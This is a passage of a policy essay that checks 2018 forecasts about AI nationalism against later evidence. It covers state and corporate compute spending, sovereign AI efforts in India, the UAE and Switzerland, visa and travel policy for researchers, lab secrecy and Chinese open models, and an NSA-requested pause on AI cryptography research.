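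Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion (about $1.5 billion) for AI computing over five years. Anthropic currently spends that much in two weeks.

A state that wanted its own equipment would face a similar bill. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for a hypothetical American site full of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation servers, so a real one could cost much more or less. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion and will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. Epoch AI forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater project could cost more than $100 billion when complete.

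The owner also has to keep paying, because the chips age. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of the typical site at about $8.5 billion a year with the purchase price spread over the equipment's working life, or $13 billion if the computers last only three years. Unlike with a bridge, a government has to rebuild most of a leading data centre within a few years to keep it from falling behind.

### Private money and public money

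Five American companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists up to $220 billion for Amazon, $205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft, $145 billion for Meta and $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The total is approaching the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets.

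The companies have already spent most of this money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $515 billion spent by the four largest in the first nine months of the year, out of the $720–740 billion they planned for the full year. Public programmes are much harder to add up because governments announce totals that cover different periods and purposes.

| Place | Public money | Period | What the figure covers |
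|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | About €10 billion ($11.4 billion) | Sites due by mid-2028 | Planned EU and national money for large data centres |
| France | About €2.5 billion ($2.9 billion) | Since 2021 | AI within the France 2030 investment programme |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) | Five years from 2024 | The IndiaAI Mission: computing, models, data and training |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) | 2026 | All AI spending in the government's budget plan |
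| Japan | About ¥1.2 trillion ($7.9 billion) | Year from April 2026 | Industry ministry support for chips and AI together |
| Abu Dhabi | No published budget | Since 2024 | MGX, a state-backed investor that reportedly aims to manage $100 billion |

The European figure is much larger than the sum initially committed. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Public bodies would pay €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will pay another €20 billion. When bidding opened, only about €1 billion was committed, and the chips were still going to come from America, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

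Even if all €30 billion arrives, it would come to about $34 billion, less than the price of one typical gigawatt data centre. If the seven sites used Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, together they would equal about 1.75 million H100s. Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, already has the equivalent of about 1.5 million, on Epoch AI's figures. The Commission wants its sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). By then Meta expects to have a site equivalent to 3.7 million H100s. Newer chips would raise the European total, but Meta can also buy them.

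Governments also blur the line between public and private money. In February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, more than forty times the France 2030 sum. Nearly all of it was private or foreign investment, including €30–50 billion that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised for a data centre campus. American public support is easy to miss because much of it never appears as spending. Most states, for example, exempt data centre equipment from sales tax.

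South Korea allows the fairest comparison over time, because it had a costed AI plan in 2018 and has a large AI budget now. Its 2018 plan was worth about $2 billion over five years, or $0.4 billion a year. The McKinsey estimate that Hogarth cited for the largest technology companies was $20–30 billion, so the midpoint gives:

2018: $25 billion ÷ $0.4 billion ≈ 60

2026: $828 billion ÷ $7 billion ≈ 120

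The gap doubled even though South Korea increased its annual spending more than twentyfold in its own currency. This comparison overstates the change a little, because the 2018 figure was for AI alone (and was two years old), whereas the 2026 figure is for all capital investment. If three quarters of that investment is for AI, the ratio is about 90. The South Korean budget also covers more kinds of spending than the old plan did. Still, one of the most determined governments in the world did not close the gap, despite roughly tripling its AI budget in a single year.

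Even if only three quarters of the $828 billion is for AI, these five companies alone are investing 20 to 30 times what the largest technology companies spent on AI in McKinsey's estimate. That is well within the 10- to 100-fold increase Hogarth forecast. But he expected states to cause the increase by mobilising as the United States had for the atomic bomb, and it came from companies competing for customers. French public spending on AI has less than doubled, from about €0.3 billion a year under the 2018 plan to about €0.5 billion a year since.

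Companies may not keep spending at this rate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and fears about the spending helped cut the value of technology shares by more than $1 trillion in one day. A crash would make chips cheaper for everyone, including governments, but it would also tempt governments to cut their own programmes, so it is hard to say who would gain.

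### Which parts a state can control

Sovereign AI is easier to judge part by part, because a country can be strong in one part and very weak in another. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, divides AI into ten layers, from minerals to skilled people. Six of these layers are enough to show where a middle-sized state has a choice.

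| Layer | Who mostly supplies it | What a middle-sized state can control |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Domestic power companies | A lot, if it has spare electricity and can connect new sites quickly |
| Chips | Nvidia as designer, Taiwan as manufacturer | Very little, unless it makes something the others need |
| Data centres | American cloud companies | Location and ownership, though it must import the equipment |
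| Models | American and Chinese developers | A model some way behind the best, or its own version of someone else's |
| Data | Archives, hospitals, broadcasters, the web | Public records and material in its own languages |
| Rules | Governments | Its own law, as far as trading partners tolerate it |

Energy is less of an obstacle than European politicians often suggest. The European Commission says electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). On Epoch AI's assumptions, a gigawatt site uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $0.6 billion at American prices. Doubling or tripling the price adds $0.6–1.2 billion to a total annual cost of $8.5 billion, an increase of 7–14%. That would hurt a business with thin margins, but a government that cares about security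 could bear it. France's net electricity exports in 2024 were 89 billion kilowatt-hours, enough for twelve such sites. Singapore has far less room, and stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019 because of the land and power they used.

Chips are the hardest layer of AI for smaller states to secure. Nvidia supplied processors for 52% of the national AI infrastructure projects that the Center for a New American Security tracked. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, cites this figure to show how widely countries depend on the company. Money doesn't solve this, because a buyer may also need permission. Since November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the four countries Hogarth thought could compete head to head. A few middle-sized countries have leverage over chip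 supply. South Korea makes most of the memory that AI chips need, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment. Neither country can make a leading AI chip alone, but each can retaliate against anyone who tries to cut it off.

Companies own most of the world's large AI computing systems, according to a study of 500 of them reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, although data centres look like an easier layer for a state to own. A state can require a foreign company to put its servers inside the country, which protects against a cut cable and may help local police get the data. It gives much less protection against the foreign company's own government, which can still give the company orders.

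Tanner and colleagues rank the EU's member states as leaders in every layer except computing hardware, which seems generous. They count digital infrastructure as a European strength, but a country can host infrastructure it doesn't control, and the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites.

### India: borrowed money, borrowed chips, its own rules

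The IndiaAI Mission mostly subsidises approved start-ups and researchers to rent chips from private Indian companies, rather than buying computers itself. By early 2026 the scheme had brought together about 38,000 processors, and users paid around 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour, well under half the usual commercial rate. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, because it spreads the money among many users and leaves the companies with the risk that the chips go out of date.

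The best-known beneficiary is Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru that the government chose in 2025 to build a national language model. Sarvam got the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s and a subsidy worth about $12 million. It built its first release that year on a model from the French company Mistral, and the release drew scorn when only a few hundred people downloaded it in two days. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, with a focus on Indian languages.

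That month India also agreed to host a supercomputer from the UAE. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, will install it together with an Emirati university and Cerebras, an American chip company. Joshi says the money is Emirati and the chips are American, but the machine will operate under Indian rules, which require the data to stay in India. Joshi treats the deal as a model for countries that can't do everything themselves.

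The machine is small by the standards of the leading companies. Its advertised speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion operations a second. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, the machine is as fast as about 8,000 H100 chips, and Colossus 2 is more than 180 times as powerful. A machine of this size can train useful models for Hindi or Tamil, but not one that rivals the best American models.

American companies are investing much more in India than the Indian state is. In late 2025 Google promised $15 billion over five years, mostly for a data centre campus in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four. The two pledges total 26 times the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Foreign companies will own most of the plentiful computing power in India.

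### The UAE: what money can buy

The UAE has cheap energy, empty land and enormous state funds, which most middle-sized states lack. It also started early, but its first famous sovereign model was trained in an American company's cloud. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, rented from Amazon, to train Falcon 180B, the largest of its 2023 models.

To go further, the UAE had to choose between the United States and China. G42 had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. It sold those investments and agreed to remove the Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati leadership announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42 is building the first gigawatt of capacity, which OpenAI and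 Oracle are to operate.

According to early reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies working there. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved far fewer for G42, up to 35,000 of the newest chips, and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Both had to accept strict security and reporting requirements. The UAE had also promised to match its spending on the campus with investment in American data centres.

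The Emiratis did well out of this by most measures, as they will have one of the largest AI sites outside the United States and China. But each further shipment needs a licence, which a later administration could refuse. The UAE has bought a good position inside the American system but not independence from it, and few other countries could afford to do the same.

### What a public model achieved

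Switzerland took a cheaper and more open approach. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, which hardly any leading developer does. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, a language some 60,000 people speak.

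The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters. Training it took around 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. At commercial rents of $2–3 an hour, that would cost $12–18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. On tests of general knowledge, the model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, by then more than a year old. It was clearly behind the best open-weight models at mathematics and programming.

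Money explains only part of that gap. Apertus took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V3, a stronger model released nine months earlier. DeepSeek's model had a more efficient design, and its engineers had been building such models for longer. The Swiss team also excluded data from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it.

Apertus may still be the better choice for a public administration that wants to know exactly what went into its software. It cost less than a few kilometres of motorway, and nobody can withdraw it. It also shows that, at this level of spending, even a rich and technically excellent country gets a decent model that is a year or more behind the leading ones.

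### The dependence Kai-Fu Lee warned of

Hogarth took his bleakest prediction from Kai-Fu Lee, who thought that countries unable to tax American and Chinese AI companies enough to support their own workers would have to negotiate with whichever power supplied their AI. They would accept welfare payments in return for letting that power's companies continue to profit from their people. Hogarth called this "a new kind of colonialism" and gave the example of Zimbabwe, which agreed in 2018 to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese company, to improve the company's facial recognition.

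Events have supported the part about tax. In June 2025 Canada, another of Hogarth's four potential competitors, dropped a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies hours before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The tax covered advertising, online marketplaces and similar services, but a government that can't tax Google's revenue from advertising will also find it hard to tax what the company earns from AI.

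So far, AI suppliers have not made the welfare payments that Lee imagined they would use to keep their customers quiet. The money has moved the other way. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In 2025, Japan promised $550 billion and South Korea promised $350 billion to get lower tariffs. These deals cover far more than AI, but they suggest that a country with something its partners need will charge for it.

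The US government also promotes AI exports as a matter of policy. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages, in which a group of American companies offers a foreign buyer chips, cloud services, models, security and applications together, with help from government lenders. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on the technology of America's adversaries. A small technology ministry can buy a single package much more easily than the separate parts, but the package is also much harder to replace, because a dispute over one part can put all the others at risk.

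The main alternative is Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Governments close to the United States use them too. In 2025 the Emirati university working with G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and running on Cerebras chips. The same year, Singapore's national programme switched its main model for South-East Asian languages from Meta's Llama to Qwen. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its competition to build a sovereign model, after finding that Naver had used part of Qwen to handle images.

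Open weights protect a country because once a ministry has a copy on its own servers, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch it off. But the ministry still needs chips, which are usually American. It also inherits whatever the developer trained into the model, including China's official line on subjects like Taiwan, though engineers can remove some of that with further training. And it depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models for free. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they have a strong reason to start charging.

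The withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 showed how little say foreign customers have over their access. They lost it for nineteen days because of an American government decision about American security, in which their own governments had no part. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses can have relied on it yet. Had it been available for a year, a hospital that had built its records system on it would have been in serious trouble. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month, organisations vetted by the American government got it first, so foreign companies could have to wait for tools that their American competitors already have.

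The order to cut off a service can also come from a government other than the supplier's own. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had imposed sanctions on it, although India had not. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Nayara had lost access to ordinary office software, but a company that had handed its planning and accounts to AI agents would have had much more to lose.

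### Interdependence or independence?

Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can be sovereign in every layer, and recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list what it depends on in each layer, decide which weaknesses it can afford to fix, and spread its remaining dependencies among several suppliers and allies. It would also use technical standards and its own purchasing to keep the ability to switch suppliers. Joshi reaches much the same view from the Indian and Emirati cases.

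The Brookings paper is surely right that full independence is out of reach. Even the United States depends on Taiwan for chips and on China for rare earths. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all give money to Brookings, which says that donations don't influence its findings. The paper's advice to keep buying from abroad, but carefully, suits those donors well, though that doesn't make it wrong.

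A better objection is that interdependence only protects a country if its partners also depend on it. China made the United States suspend an export rule in 2025 because it could withhold rare earths. South Korea and the Netherlands have similar but weaker leverage. Canada, with strong researchers and some minerals, has less to bargain with, and a country like Portugal or Kenya has very little. For them, "managed interdependence" may just mean depending on two suppliers instead of one. Buying from several American companies doesn't help much either if the US government can restrict them all with one order.

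This is why some Europeans want to go further. The Commission report that McNeil quotes warns that reliance on American providers carries "risks to service continuity, endangering operational autonomy". In 2025 the supporters of EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure from chips to applications, proposed spending €300 billion over ten years, or about $34 billion a year. That is huge by the standards of European technology policy, but only about 4% of what the five American companies plan to invest in 2026.

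A purely European system on that budget would be worse and more expensive than the American one for many years, which would hurt European businesses that had to use it. Europe has tried before, but Mistral, its strongest AI developer, has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek, even though it runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres.

Independence in AI is a matter of degree, though the argument often treats it as all or nothing. How much a country needs depends on what it must be able to do if a supplier cuts it off. Building the world's best model would take tens of billions of dollars a year and permission to buy the chips. But a country could keep its hospitals, tax office and army running on an adequate model for a year or two if it had a copy of a good open-weight model, a few thousand chips that it already owned, and people who knew how to run them. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer,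 cost around 100 million francs, and nearly every country Hogarth named could pay for a reserve like that several times over. Such a reserve is a realistic and fairly cheap form of independence, although the country would have to replace the chips every few years and test the arrangement regularly, which governments are often bad at.

### Verdict on smaller states and public spending

Hogarth was wrong that smaller states could compete directly. He qualified the claim with "in theory", and his figure for compute was still about right for a leading laboratory in 2023. But he treated the cost of compute as if it would stay small beside a state's budget, even though he already knew that the need for compute was rising fast. None of the four countries he named has tried to match what the leading American companies spend. Germany could perhaps afford to, but Singapore could not, and all four would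 have to buy the chips from someone else.

Hogarth's claim about the scale of investment was partly right. Total investment has grown by a multiple within his range of 10 to 100, but companies supplied nearly all the money. Public spending has grown that much in South Korea, though even there it has lost ground to company spending. It has not grown that much in France, and it would in the EU if the promised money arrived.

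Lee, whose warning Hogarth endorsed, was right that other countries would become dependent but wrong about how. Most countries rely on American or Chinese suppliers for their AI, and at least one has given up a tax under American pressure. But none lives on payments from either power. Richer countries have instead been paying for access, and poorer ones have mostly used models they could download.

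## People and research results: recruiting, restricting travel and publishing less

A country that can't make its own chips may still be able to recruit people who know how to use them. Hogarth estimated in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and perhaps 70,000 could understand the work well enough to help turn it into products. He did not explain how he reached either number, so they are best read as an investor's guess at the relative sizes of the two groups.

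What a government should do depends on whether progress comes mainly from a few exceptional scientists or from large numbers of competent engineers, mathematicians and physicists. If it comes from a few, as the atomic bomb did from people like Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, a small country can compete by recruiting a few dozen of them. Hogarth thought Britain and Canada were already much stronger in such people than their size would suggest. The United States and China have the advantage if large numbers matter more.

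In practice, a large pool of engineers and a small elite are hard to separate, because a larger pool produces more exceptional engineers. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, traced about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. This elite is small, but it was mostly trained at Chinese universities, which is discouraging for a country with as few people as Canada.

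The field has also outgrown Hogarth's numbers. NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025 and accepted about a quarter. At six or seven authors each, the accepted papers list roughly 35,000 names, with some repeats. Most of those people don't do leading research, but one conference now lists about half as many authors as the 70,000 people he thought could follow the research at all.

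### Visas

Some governments were recruiting researchers before the essay appeared. China began its Thousand Talents programme in 2008, and in 2017 Canada promised to process skilled technology workers' work permits within two weeks. Such offers have become more common since the essay.

| Place | Measure | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Global Talent visa, February 2020 | No job offer needed and no annual limit |
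| Britain | Global Talent Fund, June 2025 | £54 million over five years for 60–80 researchers and team members |
| Canada | Work permits for holders of American H-1B visas, July 2023 | 10,000 places, which filled within two days |
| Canada | Recruitment plan, November 2025 | C$1.7 billion to attract more than 1,000 researchers |
| European Union | Choose Europe, May 2025 | €500 million for 2025–2027 |
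| China | K visa, October 2025 | For young science and technology graduates, with no employer as sponsor |

None of these schemes is limited to AI, and several have more to do with American politics than with machine learning. Canada aimed its 2023 permits at foreigners already working in the United States on insecure visas. The EU launched its programme while the Trump administration was cutting research budgets and quarrelling with universities.

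American policy has both encouraged and restricted the entry of foreign researchers and students. In October 2023 President Biden told officials to make it easier for AI experts to get visas, but the United States was still enforcing a 2020 ban on graduate students with links to China's military research. American border officers questioned or turned away quite a few Chinese graduate students, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). In May 2025 the secretary of state promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

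Trump then put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, for twelve months from 21 September 2025. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. Officials said a month later that the fee did not apply to people already in the country who were changing from a student visa. A company could therefore hire a Chinese graduate of Stanford without paying the fee, but would owe it if it recruited the same person from Beijing or Paris.

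The $100,000 US fee makes little difference to the competition for Hogarth's 700. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, and the fee is 0.04% of that. It matters far more to a start-up that needs ordinary engineers, or to a university that would have to pay more than a junior researcher's annual salary in fees before the person arrived.

In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, Simon (2026) argues that keeping Chinese students out harms American research more than it harms China, because the United States is unusually good at attracting and retaining strong Chinese students. That was true of students who came in the past, but it may be less true of those now choosing where to study.

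### Chinese limits on leaving

China has tried to keep researchers at home as well as attract them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. Officials reportedly feared travellers might give away secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

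A few weeks later The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed their company's sale to Meta.

China has published no rule on these travel restrictions, so outsiders don't know how many people they affect. But they fit the idea of AI nationalism better than any visa scheme does, because officials were treating these people's knowledge as a national asset. Hogarth mentioned China's incentives for foreign researchers but did not predict that a state would stop its own researchers from travelling.

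### Where researchers train and work

Most of the evidence on migration comes from conference papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled authors whose papers NeurIPS had accepted, counted each as coming from the country of their first degree, and looked up where they had studied and worked since. MIT Technology Review reported that, by this method, the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from almost three-fifths in 2019 to two-fifths in 2022. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the United States was still the most popular place to work, and by a wide margin among authors in roughly the top 2%. It also found that people from the United States and China made up 75% of the top researchers at American institutions, up from 58% in 2019.

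A later study applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. About half had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the American share fell from 20% to 12%. Nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

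By these figures, the share of all authors who had taken their first degree in China and stayed there rose from at most about 10% in 2019 (29% × 35%) to about 35% in 2025 (50% × 70%).

Most Chinese researchers already in America have stayed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) took MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors and traced them six years later. Of 100 Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions, 87 were still at American universities or companies, according to Ben's Bites' *CEIP study*. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be seven points higher or lower. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a similar, older finding that nine in ten Chinese students who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

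Both results can be true because they describe different people. The 87 had built careers in America before relations got worse, while most of China's gain comes from younger researchers who never left. Six years may also be too short to show how many will return. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage project that follows 10,969 researchers through their public profiles, estimates that people who return to China typically do so after seven to ten years. If that is right, many in Carnegie's sample who will return have not done so yet.

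Counting conference authors also leaves out researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic who no longer publish, however good they are. Some of the apparent American decline since 2019 will therefore reflect secrecy at American companies, though no study has measured how much.

### Pay, policy or opportunity

Companies can offer researchers far more money than governments do. Britain's Global Talent Fund works out at roughly £770,000 a person, including research costs, and Canada's plan at up to C$1.7 million. Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than three times the value of the entire British fund.

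Yet pay mostly explains which company people join. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, gives a simpler reason for moves between countries. He told KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but by 2025 there were plenty of chances to do it in China. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and went home to found Moonshot AI. A doctoral student in Texas guessed that about 30% of the AI researchers around them were going back, over twice the rate Carnegie found among older researchers, but that guess is based only on the student's acquaintances.

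Companies created most of those opportunities, but a government paid for many of the universities that made them possible. Of the ten institutions where the most NeurIPS 2025 authors earned their first degrees, nine are in China. Decades of spending on education have probably done more for China than any visa or recruitment bonus. Governments can disrupt the movement of researchers much faster than they can create it, and a travel ban or a hostile border interview takes effect at once.

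### Why laboratories stopped publishing

Hogarth also expected less research to cross borders through publication. He thought laboratories would most likely keep certain important results private so that malicious actors could not use them. He compared such results to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. It probably took a large expert team to build, but once it had spread, anyone could study and copy it. He also worried that if laboratories or whole countries "go dark", the biggest companies and states would gain most, because they depend least on other people's results, and that this would make the rivalry worse.

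Laboratories have kept research secret for three main reasons: to prevent misuse by criminals or terrorists, to keep a commercial advantage and to protect national security. The State of AI Report made a narrower forecast in 2018, that an institution would hold back key work "due to geopolitical concerns". It counts that forecast as correct because of two decisions, but neither decision really matches what it predicted.

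In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. It feared that its insights might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. It also wanted to let its researchers think without constantly asking whether an idea was safe to publish. Competition between states was not among its main reasons.

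The other was OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about it but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion, to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The case's closest link to geopolitics is that OpenAI's researchers listed state-sponsored groups among those who might abuse the model.

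GPT-2 matches the essay's prediction almost exactly and came only eight months later. But a strict grader would have marked the report's version of that prediction wrong, which would leave Hogarth with only one of his seven dated forecasts on the politics of AI correct.

AI companies later became much more secretive, mainly for commercial reasons, and were hiding their methods from each other at least as much as from China. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and the amount of computing it had used, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic, mainly to protect its products.

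### China's open models

Hogarth wondered whether China was openly publishing all its research. He did not foresee that Chinese companies would become the main source of strong free models while American companies increasingly kept theirs private. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that worked through problems step by step, under a licence that let anyone use it commercially. It also described the training method in detail. Alibaba, Moonshot and others released strong models of their own.

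Openness began as a business decision. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving technology, and that publishing helps attract talented people. Openness also suits companies that many foreign customers don't trust, because those customers can run the models themselves.

Companies adopted open models first, and the Chinese government later made them part of its national strategy. In a national AI plan of August 2025, the State Council promised to support open-source AI and encouraged universities to count students' contributions to it towards their degrees.

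The strategy does not prevent Chinese companies from competing at the top. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on one widely used ranking of models for building websites. The State of AI Report points out that it led in one task, not overall.

The United States responded by promoting American open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for leading American open models and said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Two weeks later OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Meta had been the main American supplier of open models, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote that summer that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.

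In 2025 Benaich predicted that a major laboratory would return to open models to win over the Trump administration. The State of AI Report graded this a hit, citing releases by Nvidia and the start-up Poolside and a promise from another start-up, Reflection. The grade is generous in the same way as the 2018 one. Neither start-up is a leading laboratory, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to release open models, because it sells more chips when more people run their own. The report gives no evidence that any of the three acted to please Trump.

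So the two governments were restricting exports to each other while encouraging their companies to give models away. Giving models away is also a way to compete, because it can make a country the one whose models everyone builds on.

### The pause in cryptography research

The clearest case of secrecy for national security came in late 2026. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a faster way to solve one, everyone has to move to a system that relies on a different problem, because no software patch will fix the old one. The move takes years, and spies who have stored old messages can read them later. Publishing such a method early would greatly help attackers.

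At first Anthropic published openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it posted on 28 July 2026, describes how a model helped its researchers find attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, then asked them to stop the work, partly for fear that China might steal it.

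*The New York Times* made the request public on 3 December. Faisal (2026) explains in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency had made it weeks earlier and wanted any further research to be done by a small team working closely with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused, but Reuters' sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had, Anthropic since October and Google since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

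Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement that neither confirmed nor announced a pause. They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses, and both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

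The White House circulated the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as an attempt to calm people after a week of confusing warnings, during which the price of bitcoin plunged.

The case for keeping a method secret is much stronger than the case for stopping the research. Secrecy gives banks and hospitals time to change their systems before attackers learn the method. Stopping the research helps only if other people can't make the same discovery. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from doing the same research. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said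 the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees it.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that gap applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. The supporters' best reply is that a result stolen from an American laboratory would erase the whole lead at once.

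The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to Geo News. Researchers doing sensitive work would need American security clearances, and the agency would see important findings first. The United States normally grants clearances only to citizens, so some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results. American companies rely heavily on foreign researchers, and rules meant to keep knowledge in the country might persuade some of them to leave.

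### Verdict on researchers and publishing

Hogarth was partly right that states would compete for AI researchers. More governments have offered visas and money since 2018, and China has gone further than he expected by restricting travel. But most of the schemes cover all of science, and some of the largest were responses to American immigration and research policy. The US government, which had the most to lose, spent much of 2025 making the country less attractive to researchers. Companies have had more influence than governments over where the best-known researchers work, and universities have had more influence over where new researchers come from.

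He was partly right about publishing too. Leading laboratories now keep much of their important work private, and GPT-2 and the cryptography findings both fit the reason he gave for expecting this. But the largest change, which began in 2023, was mainly meant to protect products. He also suggested that whole countries might stop publishing their research, and so far the United States has come much closer to this than China has.

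## Whether states lead the competition, and what it costs

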